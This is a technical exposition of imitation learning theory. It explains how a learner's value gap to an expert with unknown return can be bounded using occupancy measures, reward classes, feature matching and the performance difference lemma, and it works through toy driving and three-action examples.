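# Bounding a learner's return against an expert whose value is unknown

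## Policies, returns and experts whose value is unknown

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from records of another agent's behaviour. The program is the learner and the agent it copies is the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the expert as one or more proficient agents, human or otherwise. Under their definition, the records may contain both states and actions, or only the states the expert passed through.

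People use imitation mostly when they can demonstrate what they want but cannot write it down as a formula. Driving is the usual example. A driver trades off speed, following distance and comfort, and *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as its example because it is hard to specify exactly how to weigh such aims. Without a formula, the learner sees what the expert did but has no score for how well the expert did it. Theorists of imitation ask how much worse than the expert such a learner can do, and they need some terms to state that question precisely.

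### Decisions, rewards and values

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) define it in their draft textbook *Reinforcement Learning* using a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For a travel-booking chatbot, the state is the transcript so far, the action is the next thing to say, and the reward might be 1 if the customer ends up with a ticket.

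A policy π is a rule that gives a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of the rewards it collects:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. Each reward has γ times the weight of the one before it, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), called the effective horizon. Since no single reward exceeds 1, no policy's return can exceed this sum. The bound is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. The name is slightly misleading because rewards after the horizon still count. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry only about 65% of the total weight.

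Discounting can also be interpreted as the process ending after each step with probability 1−γ. An episode then lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the undiscounted sum of its rewards is an unbiased estimate of the discounted return.

V^π(s) is the return that π earns when it starts from s. Q^π(s, a) is the return when the agent takes any action a in s and follows π from then on. So Q^π(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V^π of the next state, and V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions π might take. The advantage of action a in s is A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

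For example, a toy car earns 1 for every step it begins in its lane and 0 for every step it begins off the road, and once off the road it stays there. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always steers straight has V = 10 from the lane. If the car swerves once, it collects 1 for the current step and nothing afterwards, so Q(lane, swerve) = 1 and the advantage of swerving is −9. If the policy had been able to steer back onto the road, the same swerve would have reduced the return far less. The advantage measures the effect of a single action when the policy takes over afterwards, so it depends on how well the policy can recover from that action.

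Many papers drop the discount factor and give every episode a fixed length of H steps, called the horizon. The return is then the expected sum of H rewards, and V and Q carry an index for the current step because a state's value depends on how many steps remain. The policy may also change from step to step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, assume that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and some number R. If each step can earn up to 1, R can be as large as H. If only the final outcome counts, as when a long answer is graded right or wrong, R can be 1 regardless of the answer's length. A shortfall of 1 is trivial when the total can reach 1,000 but a complete failure when it cannot exceed 1, so a bound on the shortfall is hard to interpret without knowing R.

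Comparing two policies requires a way to say where each of them spends its time. The occupancy measure of π is the normalised, discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

d^π(s, a) = (1−γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

If the toy car swerves at its first step, then with γ = 0.9 its occupancy is 0.1 in the lane and 0.9 off the road. Multiplying each share by its reward, adding the results and dividing by 1−γ gives the return, 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1, which matches the Q value above. This works for every policy and every reward function. A policy therefore affects its return only through its occupancy measure, with the rewards as weights.

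The other tool is total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For a finite list of outcomes, this equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the outcomes' probabilities. If an expert at a junction brakes, coasts or accelerates with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the learner does so with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance is ½(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2. When both policies are deterministic, the distance at a state is 0 if they choose the same action there and 1 if they don't. Some authors leave out the half, so otherwise identical theorems can differ by factors of two.

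Averaging this distance over states gives the per-state error, ε. The average needs a stated distribution of states, and it matters a great deal whether those are the states the expert visits or the ones the learner visits.

### Learning with no reward in sight

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. Given recorded pairs of states and expert actions, the learner chooses the policy π in a class Π that maximises Σᵢ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ), the log-probability of the recorded actions. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, it can minimise the squared error instead. An early example is Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN (1988), a neural network that steered a van from camera images. The lecture slides *Introduction to Imitation Learning & the Behavior Cloning Algorithm* present the pre-training of language models as behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the state and the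 next word as the action. Most of the theory also assumes realizability, which means that the expert's policy belongs to Π.

Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that accounts for the expert's behaviour, then finds a policy that does well under it. This takes more than recordings of the expert, because the learner has to try policies out in the environment or in a model of it. The reward function is also not unique. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. They showed that their algorithm finds a policy that performs close to the expert under this unknown reward, even though it may never recover the expert's weights.

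In learning from comparisons, a person judges outcomes instead of demonstrating the task. The person looks at two outcomes, such as two stretches of simulated driving, and says which is better. The learner usually fits a reward function to many such answers and then optimises it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents this way in 2017 on Atari games and simple robot tasks. Because the person never scores either outcome, the learner finds out which is better but not how good either one is.

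### Two kinds of ignorance

An expert can be unknown to the learner in two ways. The learner may not know the expert's policy, because it has seen only a sample of the expert's actions, or it may not know the expert's return, because it has seen no rewards.

A learner can know an expert's policy without knowing its expected return J, or can estimate J without knowing the policy. A firm that trains a small language model to reproduce a large one can see the large model's probability for every next word, so it has the full reference policy, but it may still have no measure of how good the large model's answers are. In contrast, a log of an old control system might record the reward at every step but not the program that chose the actions. A learner would then have to infer the policy, but could estimate J directly by averaging the logged returns.

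Recording more state-action pairs reduces uncertainty about the expert's policy, but no number of pairs comparably reduces uncertainty about its return. Suppose the pairs are M independent draws from the expert's occupancy measure, and the policy class Π is finite and contains the expert's policy. Agarwal and colleagues show that, under behaviour cloning, the squared total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states, is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/M with probability at least 1−δ. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the average distance is below 0.06. With a million pairs, it is below 0.006.

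Usually both kinds of ignorance hold at once. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an example about learning to drive from drone footage of human drivers following the car in front on a motorway. In a simplified version, the driver either accelerates (X = 1) or does not (X = 0), the resulting distance Y to the car in front equals X, and the driver accelerates 90% of the time. The reward is αY, where α is a number that does not appear in the footage, so the driver's expected reward is 0.9α. This is 9 if α is 10 and −9 if α is −10, but the footage is the same in both cases. The text concludes that, in general, when the reward function is unknown, no policy's expected reward is identifiable from such data, even with a correct causal diagram.

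The physics of this example is crude, but the argument requires only that α has no influence on anything the drone can film. The 90% is also uncertain. A learner with a hundred clips might count 86 accelerations or 93, and on a real road the frequency varies with speed, weather and traffic, most combinations of which appear once or never. The learner can therefore estimate the policy only roughly, and cannot estimate its value at all. Even so, a learner that copied the 90% exactly would earn 0.9α, the same as the driver, whatever the value of α.

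The usual approach is to assume that the expert's policy π_E is good enough, meaning that its return J(π_E) is at least some threshold τ. If the learner can then show that it falls short of the expert's return by at most g, its own return is at least τ − g. This reasoning is sound, but while the learner may be able to derive g from its data and assumptions, τ has to come from outside them, for example from an accident record, a driving licence or trust in the person who made the recordings.

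### The expert, the best policy and the source of the data

Saying that a learner "does well" means comparing it with something, and the literature uses at least three comparators. The reference policy is the policy the learner is compared with.

In imitation learning the reference policy is normally the expert, and the quantity of interest is the value gap, J(π_E) − J(π), where π_E is the expert's policy and π is the learner's. This definition does not require the expert to perform well, and Foster and colleagues state that their expert is an arbitrary policy, not assumed optimal. The gap is negative when the learner outperforms the expert.

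A learner can have a small value gap and still fall well short of the best possible policy. Suppose γ = 0.99, so that no return can exceed 100, and the best policy earns 95, the expert 80 and the learner 77. The value gap is 3, but the learner is 18 short of the best policy. The expert's own shortfall accounts for 15 of those points, and copying the expert faithfully does not reduce it. Textbooks often treat the expert as the best policy. Agarwal and colleagues assume for simplicity that the expert is optimal, which turns a bound on the value gap into a bound on the distance from the best policy, but this assumption is seldom believable for human experts. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) instead starts from an expert whose return is high but possibly below the best, and aims to outperform that expert by adding exploration of the environment to the demonstrations.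 The symbol π* can also cause confusion, because it stands for the best policy in much of the field but for an arbitrary expert in the paper by Foster and colleagues.

The policy that produced the data is the expert when one person provides clean demonstrations, but the two can differ when recordings are pooled. If half of the motorway footage comes from a careful driver with a return of 80 and half from a reckless one with a return of 40, the pooled occupancy measure is the average of the two drivers' measures. By a result in Agarwal and colleagues, a single policy has exactly this average as its own occupancy measure. In each state, that policy takes each action with the same frequency as in the pooled data, and its return is 60. A learner that clones the pooled data perfectly therefore has no value gap to this policy, but a gap of 20 to the careful driver its designers meant it to imitate.

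In interactive imitation, another common arrangement, the learner chooses the actions and the expert says what it would have done at each state the learner reaches. The states therefore come from the learner's policy, and only the action labels come from the expert. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, study both this arrangement and learning from a fixed set of recordings. The learner observes no reward in either setting, and they remark that it is unclear how a learner could then estimate the expert's values directly. They still aim for a guarantee about value, namely that with probability at least 1−δ, the learner's return falls short of the expert's by no more than a chosen tolerance.

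Guaranteeing that J(π_E) − J(π) is small seems odd at first, because neither return is available. What can a learner guarantee about this difference when it cannot measure J(π_E)?

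## How a gap can be bounded when neither value is known

A learner that cannot measure J(π_E) can still guarantee a ceiling on the gap, because the expert and the learner face the same reward function and differ only in how often they visit each state-action pair. If ⟨d, r⟩ stands for the sum Σ d(s, a)·r(s, a), the earlier formula for the return becomes J(π) = ⟨d_π, r⟩/(1−γ). Subtracting the learner's return from the expert's leaves

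J(π_E) − J(π) = ⟨d_E − d_π, r⟩ / (1−γ)

where d_E and d_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. The reward r is still unknown, but it now multiplies a difference that the learner can estimate, using recordings of the expert and runs of its own policy. If the two measures are equal, the gap is zero under every reward function. If they differ slightly, only a reward function with large values can produce a large gap.

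To turn this into a number, the learner assumes that r belongs to some class ℛ of reward functions and looks for the worst member:

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ max over r′ in ℛ of ⟨d_E − d_π, r′⟩ / (1−γ)

Since the true reward is one of the candidates, the true gap cannot exceed this maximum. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) build a general account of imitation learning on this step. They describe imitation as a game in which a discriminator picks the function on which the learner's and expert's policies differ most, and the learner changes its policy to shrink that difference.

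When ℛ contains every reward function with values between 0 and R_max, the worst member is easy to find. It pays R_max on each pair that the expert visits more often than the learner does, and 0 on all the others. The expert's excess visits to those pairs add up to the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures, so

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ R_max · TV(d_E, d_π) / (1−γ)

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) proves this inequality. No smaller bound holds for the whole class, because the gap for its worst member equals the bound. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) lets rewards run from −R_max to R_max, which doubles the constant. Only the width of the range matters, because adding the same amount to every reward changes both returns equally.

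For a fixed distance between the occupancies, the bound grows in proportion to the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). This distance compares where the two policies spend their time, not the per-state error in their action probabilities.

### An example with three actions

Suppose a program repeatedly chooses one of three actions, and its choice never affects what it can do next. With only one state, the occupancy measure is the list of action probabilities. Let γ = 0.9 and let each reward lie between 0 and 1. The expert's occupancies are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the learner's are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The total variation distance is ½(0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1, so the gap between their returns is at most 0.1/(1 − γ) = 1, whatever the rewards are.

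If the rewards are (1, 0, 0), the expert's return is 0.7/0.1 = 7 and the learner's is 6. The gap is 1, the most the bound allows. If the rewards are (0, 0, 1), the expert's return is 1 and the learner's is 2. If every action has the same reward r between 0 and 1, both returns are 10r. The expert's return could therefore be anything from 0 to 10, but the two returns never differ by more than 1.

The bound limits the difference between the returns but not their ratio. A learner with occupancies (0.8, 0.2, 0) is also at distance 0.1 from the expert. Under the rewards (0, 0, 1), the expert earns 1 and this learner earns 0, and that difference is still within the bound.

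### What the argument takes for granted

The bound is guaranteed only if the true reward lies in the assumed class. If the third action above can wreck the machine, so that the rewards are (0, 0, −1000), the expert's return is −1,000 and the learner's is −2,000. The gap is then a thousand times the bound. Similarly, in the example of the driver filmed from a drone, a learner that accelerates 85% of the time instead of 90% falls short by 0.05α, which has no upper limit unless we assume one for α. The class has to come from a source other than recordings of the expert, such as knowledge of the task or, in learning from comparisons, people's judgements of outcomes.

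To belong to the class, the reward must also depend only on the recorded state and action. For example, passengers may become uncomfortable after an hour without a stop. If the recorded state omits the time since the last stop, two policies with the same occupancies can earn different returns.

The gap can still be bounded when the true reward lies slightly outside the class. If the true reward is never further than ε_R from some member of the class, each return changes by at most ε_R/(1−γ), so the gap grows by at most 2ε_R/(1−γ). *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) includes exactly this term in its guarantee. The term can be large even when ε_R is small. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step adds 2 to the bound.

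The environment must also stay the same, since an occupancy measure depends on both the policy and the environment. Recordings of an expert driving on dry roads don't show whether the expert would slow down or slide off the road on ice. Matching the expert on dry roads therefore gives no bound on the learner's gap on ice beyond the trivial R_max/(1−γ).

Finally, the recordings must be representative samples of the expert's behaviour. If a firm keeps only the runs that ended well, the recorded occupancies describe those runs rather than the expert's overall behaviour. The inequality still holds for those occupancies, but it no longer compares the learner with the expert. Pooling a careful driver's recordings with a reckless driver's causes the same problem.

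### The expert's own shortfall

A learner's distance from the best policy π* has two parts:

J(π*) − J(π) = [J(π*) − J(π_E)] + [J(π_E) − J(π)]

The left-hand bracket is the expert's shortfall. The right-hand bracket is the value gap, which Swamy and colleagues call the imitation gap, and it is the only part that the worst-case argument bounds. In the three-action example, an expert with occupancies (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is optimal if all the actions have the same reward. If the rewards are (0, 0, 1), the best policy has a return of 10 and the same expert behaviour has a shortfall of 9.

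Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner cannot estimate the shortfall from observation alone, even if it watches the expert for longer or in more environments. Behaviour results from a reward function together with some way of planning for it, and they show that no policy splits uniquely into the two. A driver who always brakes late may like braking late, or may want to brake early and be bad at it. Preferring simple explanations does not resolve this, because it fails to separate the true explanation from others that would lead to large losses if a learner acted on them. They conclude that the learner needs "normative" assumptions, meaning assumptions about the expert's values or competence.

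The expert's shortfall also affects how hard the expert is to imitate. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (2010), Syed and Schapire assume only that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and treat the shortfall as a separate quantity. In their example, an optimal expert tosses a coin between two actions in every state. A learner that always takes the same one disagrees with the expert half the time but loses nothing, because an optimal expert would not mix in an inferior action. They show that the guaranteed gap shrinks in proportion to the learner's classification error when the expert is close to optimal, but only with the square root of that error when the expert is arbitrary.

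### Matching less by assuming more about the reward

Matching whole occupancy measures is demanding and hard to check from samples. Two drives under the same policy may have no camera images in common, so the total variation distance between the two sets of images is 1 even though the policies are identical. This problem affects generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a classifier cannot tell its state-action pairs from the expert's. Xu and colleagues analyse this method by replacing total variation with the largest difference over a limited class of functions. A simpler class makes the difference easier to estimate from a finite sample, but a class that is too simple may miss a difference that matters for the true reward.

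A smaller reward class reduces what the learner has to match. In the three-action example, suppose the designer knows that the first two actions always earn the same reward. The learner then only needs to take the third action as often as the expert does. A learner with occupancies (0, 0.9, 0.1) does this, so its gap is 0, even though it is at distance 0.7 from the expert and the general bound allows a gap of 7.

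Abbeel and Ng made this idea into an algorithm. They describe each state by k features φ(s), each between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit something. The unknown reward is w·φ(s), where the sizes of the weights in w add up to at most 1. A policy's return is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the vector of expected discounted feature totals, which they call feature expectations. If the learner's vector is within ε of the expert's in ordinary Euclidean distance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

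|J(π_E) − J(π)| = |w·(μ(π_E) − μ(π))| ≤ ε

for every allowed w. Two drivers can pass through entirely different traffic and still match, provided that their discounted totals of lane use, collisions and so on agree.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It then repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, and computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is at most ε. At that point, some random mixture of its policies has nearly the expert's feature expectations. The learner runs the mixture by drawing one policy at the start and following it throughout.

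Abbeel and Ng prove that m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ) recorded trajectories suffice for a gap of at most ε with probability 1−δ. With k = 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 19,200 trajectories. Their driving simulator also had 15 features, but they used a single two-minute recording for each driving style, so the formula is far from a practical estimate. They also tested a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried rewards. The learner needed fewer demonstrations when it was told which regions had non-zero rewards, but not how large those rewards were.

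The guarantee holds whether the expert drives well or badly. In one recorded style, "nasty", the expert tried to hit as many cars as possible. The expert's feature value for collisions was 0.117 and the learner's was 0.133. For the "nice" style, the expert's value was 0 and the learner's was 0.0001. Nobody had written down a true reward, so Abbeel and Ng could report how well the features matched but not either driver's return.

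Matching features ties the learner to the expert in both directions: it cannot do much worse, and it cannot do much better either. In their 2007 paper, Syed and Schapire removed the upper limit by assuming that the designer knows the sign of each feature. They orient every feature so that more of it is never bad, which makes every weight non-negative, and scale the weights to add up to 1. The learner then looks for the policy, possibly a random mixture, that achieves

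v* = max over π, min over w, of [w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_E)]

The problem can be treated as a game in which an opponent picks the reward weights that make the learner look worst beside the expert. The value of the game, v*, is the largest margin over the expert that the learner can guarantee. It is never negative, because the best policy for any fixed weights does at least as well as the expert, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the learner can do as well in the worst case by committing to a mixture of policies before the opponent picks the weights. With high probability, the algorithm returns a policy that satisfies J(π) ≥ J(π_E) + v* − ε. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, v* is positive, and for small enough ε the learner outperforms the expert with the same high probability, without knowing the weights.

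The same thing can happen in the three-action example. If the designer knows that the first action is never worse than the others, the learner can always take it. The learner then never earns less than the expert, and under the rewards (1, 0, 0) it earns 10 while the expert earns 7.

Syed and Schapire tested both methods in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Their "bad" expert drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times per second and left the road 8 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced these figures. The game-based learner drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. It got the same results when Syed and Schapire ran it without an expert, so the improvement in this test apparently came from the signs of the features and not from the demonstrations.

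Calling that learner better also assumes that collisions are bad. If the bad expert had been rewarded for hitting cars, the true weight on avoiding collisions would have been negative, so the guarantee would not have applied, and the learner would have earned a far lower return than the expert. A designer who is unsure of the sign of a feature's weight can include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to 0, and the learner goes back to mimicking the expert.

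### A class of experts or a class of rewards

Behaviour cloning instead assumes realizability, meaning that the expert's policy is in the class Π, while the reward can be anything within its range. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares this with assuming that the reward belongs to a known class ℛ while the expert may follow any policy. In its question-answering setting, the learner sees m questions, each with one expert answer, and must then answer new questions from the same source. A reward between 0 and 1 measures the quality of an answer. Each question involves only one decision, so a policy's return is the expected reward of its answer, with no discounting.

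If a finite class Π of candidate experts contains the true one, fitting the policy by maximum likelihood, as behaviour cloning does, bounds the value gap under any reward. With probability at least 1−δ, the gap after m demonstrations is at most √(6 ln(2|Π|/δ)/m), and at most 6 ln(2|Π|/δ)/m if the expert is optimal. For a million candidate experts, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, these bounds are 0.10 and 0.011.

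Maximum likelihood can fail completely when only the reward class is small. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rewards, one that accepts only 0 and one that accepts both. If the stricter reward is the true one, an optimal expert always answers 0, which is consistent with both rewards. A policy that fits the demonstrations perfectly may therefore answer 1 to every question it has not seen. Joshi and colleagues show that, for any number of demonstrations, some distribution of questions makes such a learner's accuracy arbitrarily close to zero while the expert is always right.

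The problem remains even if the learner is restricted to policies that choose evenly among all the answers a candidate reward accepts. Suppose the true reward accepts 101 answers, and the expert always gives the same one. Another candidate reward accepts 100 answers, and only the expert's answer is also accepted by the true reward. This candidate gives the expert's answer probability 1/100 instead of 1/101, so maximum likelihood selects it, by a margin that grows with more data, and the learner is right 1% of the time.

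The learner that Joshi and colleagues propose keeps a weight on each candidate reward and gives the answer with the most weighted support. In the simplest case, where answers are right or wrong and the expert is always right, it then sees the expert's answer and makes two changes:

- It discards every candidate that rejects the expert's answer.
- It doubles the weight of every candidate that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's own.

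The total weight never grows, because the learner chooses the answer with the most support. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true reward. That weight can't exceed the total, which starts at |ℛ|, so the learner makes at most log₂|ℛ| mistakes, or 19 for a million candidates, even though nobody tells it when it is wrong.

For random samples, a softer version of the same rule gives a gap of at most (16 ln|ℛ| + 12 ln(2/δ))/m when the expert is optimal. With a million candidate rewards, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, this is 0.027. For an arbitrary expert, the corresponding bound is 0.59, which is nearly useless because no gap can exceed 1. The proof bounds the gap for every reward in the class at once, so it is another form of the worst-case argument. Joshi and colleagues point out that Syed and Schapire's game also adapts to this setting, with each candidate reward as one feature.

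Joshi and colleagues show that, for optimal experts, assuming a finite class of rewards is weaker than assuming a finite class of experts. Any finite class of experts yields a class of rewards no larger than itself, in which each reward accepts exactly the answers that one of the experts might give. A learner that does nearly perfectly under the reward built from the demonstrating expert also does nearly as well as that expert under the true reward. The converse does not hold. If the only candidate reward accepts every answer, the learner needs no demonstrations to match the expert's return, but no number of demonstrations lets it reproduce the expert's choice of answers on an unlimited supply of questions. The ranking depends on the expert being optimal, because the answers a flawed expert might give cannot all be treated as correct.

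Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, keep the finite reward class but let the learner return k answers, of which only the best counts. They compare that best answer with the expert's single answer and assume nothing about the expert's quality. For any k of at least 2, they prove that with probability at least 1−δ the gap is at most

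3 ln|ℛ| / (m ln k) + (3 ln(1/δ) + 1) / m

With the same million rewards, 10,000 demonstrations and two answers per question, this is 0.007. The table shows how many demonstrations suffice for a gap of ε, leaving out constant factors. The row for several answers comes from Chakraborty and Ma, and the other rows come from Joshi and colleagues.

| What the learner assumes | Answers returned | Expert | Demonstrations that suffice |
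|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in a class Π | 1 | optimal | (ln\|Π\| + ln(1/δ)) / ε |
| Expert in a class Π | 1 | any in Π | (ln\|Π\| + ln(1/δ)) / ε² |
| Reward in a class ℛ | 1 | optimal | (ln\|ℛ\| + ln(1/δ)) / ε |
| Reward in a class ℛ | 1 | any | (ln\|ℛ\| + ln(1/δ)) / ε² |
| Reward in a class ℛ | k ≥ 2 | any | (ln\|ℛ\| / ln k + ln(1/δ)) / ε |

A second answer helps because the learner no longer has to find out which of two answers the expert slightly favours. Suppose that either a or b is correct, and the expert gives the correct one with probability ½ + 2ε. A learner allowed only one answer has to detect that small bias, which takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, while a learner allowed two can return both and always include the correct one. Chakraborty and Ma prove that the 1/ε² is unavoidable in general when a learner returns a single answer and the expert is imperfect. They also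 consider a stricter test, in which one policy must compete with the expert under every reward in the class simultaneously. The 1/ε rate still holds, but when ε is small compared with 1/k, returning more answers may no longer reduce the dependence on the class's size.

The comparison favours the learner because it gets k attempts and the expert gets one. The learner also needs a way to pick its best attempt. A checker might do this reliably for computer programs or formal proofs. For essays or advice, a judge has to choose, and Chakraborty and Ma do not settle the effect of an imperfect judge.

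Both papers' bounds are also useful only if the logarithm of the class's size is small enough. For a reward model with a million 32-bit parameters, ln|ℛ| can be as large as 22 million. Joshi and colleagues' bound for a single answer from an optimal expert then stays above 1 until there are about 355 million demonstrations. A naive implementation of their algorithm also needs time and memory proportional to the number of candidate rewards, which grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

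## How the discount factor turns per-state errors into a gap in return

Behaviour cloning reduces the per-state error ε, averaged here over the expert's occupancy measure. It does not directly control the distance between occupancy measures in the bound R_max · TV(d_E, d_π)/(1−γ). A learner with a tiny ε can still spend most of its time in states the expert never visits, because one wrong action can change every state after it.

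Converting the per-state error ε into a gap in return introduces a second factor of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), so the bound for cloning grows with 1/(1−γ)². Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this bound a hundred times larger, while the maximum possible return grows only tenfold.

### The performance difference lemma

The performance difference lemma adds up the advantages of single actions to give the whole difference between two returns. For an expert and a learner, it has an expert-states form and a learner-states form:

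J(π_E) − J(π) = (average of A^π(s, a) over pairs drawn from d_E) / (1−γ)

J(π_E) − J(π) = −(average of A^{π_E}(s, a) over pairs drawn from d_π) / (1−γ)

The expert-states form uses the learner's advantage function to score each action the expert takes in the states the expert visits. The advantage is the return the learner would gain if the expert chose one more action before the learner took over. The learner-states form instead scores each action the learner takes in the states the learner visits, by how much return that action would lose if the expert took over immediately afterwards.

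To prove the expert-states form, let the expert act and add up the following terms along its run, where V^π is the learner's value function:

Σₜ γᵗ [ rₜ + γV^π(sₜ₊₁) − V^π(sₜ) ]

Every V term except V^π(s₀) cancels, because it appears with a plus sign at one step and a minus sign at the next. This leaves the expert's discounted reward minus V^π(s₀). The average of this difference over runs is J(π_E) − J(π), because both policies start from the same distribution of states. For a given state and action, the average of the bracket is Q^π(sₜ, aₜ) − V^π(sₜ), the learner's advantage. The gap is therefore the expected discounted sum of these advantages along the expert's run, which equals their average over d_E divided by 1−γ. Swapping the two policies and reversing the sign proves the learner-states form.

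Theorists usually credit the lemma to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, which analyses how to improve a policy in small, safe steps. They multiply every value by 1−γ, so that values lie between 0 and the largest reward. On that scale, each bound below has one fewer factor of 1/(1−γ), so comparing theorems from different papers requires checking their scales first.

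The lemma is an exact equality that holds whether the expert is good or bad. A learner that sees no rewards can't compute either side, but it can bound the advantages.

### Where the two factors come from

The learner's advantage averages to zero over the learner's own actions. In the expert-states form, subtracting that zero in each state leaves

Σₐ [π_E(a | s) − π(a | s)] · Q^π(s, a)

The bracket shifts probability from some actions to others, and the total amount it shifts is the total variation distance at s. The sum is therefore at most that distance times the difference between the largest and smallest Q values. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, no two Q values differ by more than 2R_max/(1−γ). Averaging over the expert's states and dividing by 1−γ gives

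J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2R_max · ε / (1−γ)²

One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the lemma and reflects the number of discounted steps at which the learner can go wrong. The other reflects how much return the learner can lose by going wrong once, which can be as much as all the return it would have collected from then on. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the range is half as wide and the bound is R_max · ε/(1−γ)². The lecture slides *Introduction to Imitation Learning & the Behavior Cloning Algorithm* keep the factor of 2 for rewards between 0 and 1 because they bound two advantages separately. The 2 is unnecessary because one of these, the learner's advantage for its own action, is zero.

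*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) reaches the same bound through occupancy measures, the discounted shares of time a policy spends in each state. The argument is easiest to follow if the expert and the learner run side by side in copies of one environment with the same random draws. They stay in the same state until they first choose different actions, so the chance that they are in different states at step t is at most the sum of the expected per-state errors before t. Discounting and adding up these chances bounds the distance between their state occupancies by γε/(1−γ). Including the actions raises this bound to ε/(1−γ), and converting shares of time into return adds the remaining factor of 1/(1−γ).

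Training by maximum likelihood minimises an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence rather than total variation distance. This divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities. For an average divergence of κ, Xu and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that the gap in return is at most 2√2 · R_max · √κ/(1−γ)². Because of the square root, this bound can be large even when κ is small. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and κ = 0.0001, it is 283, which exceeds the largest possible gap of 200 for rewards between −1 and 1.

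The learner-states form can give a tighter bound if the expert could recover from any single mistake with little loss of return, but it requires measuring the error in states the learner visits, which takes interaction with the environment.

### The same result over a fixed number of steps

In an episode of H steps, the lemma becomes a sum over steps, and an error at step t can affect only the H − t + 1 rewards from that step on. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and the expected error is at most ε at every step, the gap is at most ε · R_max · H(H+1)/2. Most papers state the bound as ε · H² · R_max, which is about twice as large.

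Syed and Schapire proved the H² version in 2010 for a learner whose action probabilities match the expert's in all but a fraction ε of the expert's states at each step. For a deterministic learner that differs from the expert's recorded action with probability at most ε, they proved a bound of 2√ε · H² · R_max that holds for any expert. They also proved a second bound for this learner, 4ε · H³ · R_max plus the expert's shortfall from the optimal return.

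The square root comes from how the paper's proof combines two lemmas, and a direct count avoids it. At most a fraction εH of the expert's runs contain an action the learner would not have taken. The learner produces each of the other runs at least as often as the expert does, because it takes those actions with certainty. If rewards are non-negative, the learner's return therefore falls short of the expert's by at most εH · HR_max. This bound is linear in ε for every expert and, for this learner, smaller than both of the paper's bounds. The comparison between the paper's two theorems is therefore weak evidence that a near-optimal expert is easier to imitate.

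Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed the same problem at about the same time and also obtained quadratic growth in the horizon. They point out that imitation violates supervised learning's usual assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution, because the learned policy influences the states it later has to act in. Xu and colleagues extended these fixed-horizon results to the discounted setting.

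### The road and the ditch

The toy car example shows how tight the bound is. The car earns 1 for every step it begins on the road and 0 on every step after it leaves. The expert always steers straight, but the learner swerves into a ditch with probability ε at each step on the road. Since the expert never leaves the road, the learner's average error over the expert's states is exactly ε.

The expert's return is 1/(1−γ). The learner's value V on the road satisfies V = 1 + γ(1−ε)V, so V = 1/(1−γ+γε). Subtracting gives the exact gap:

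J(π_E) − J(π) = γε / ((1−γ)(1−γ+γε))

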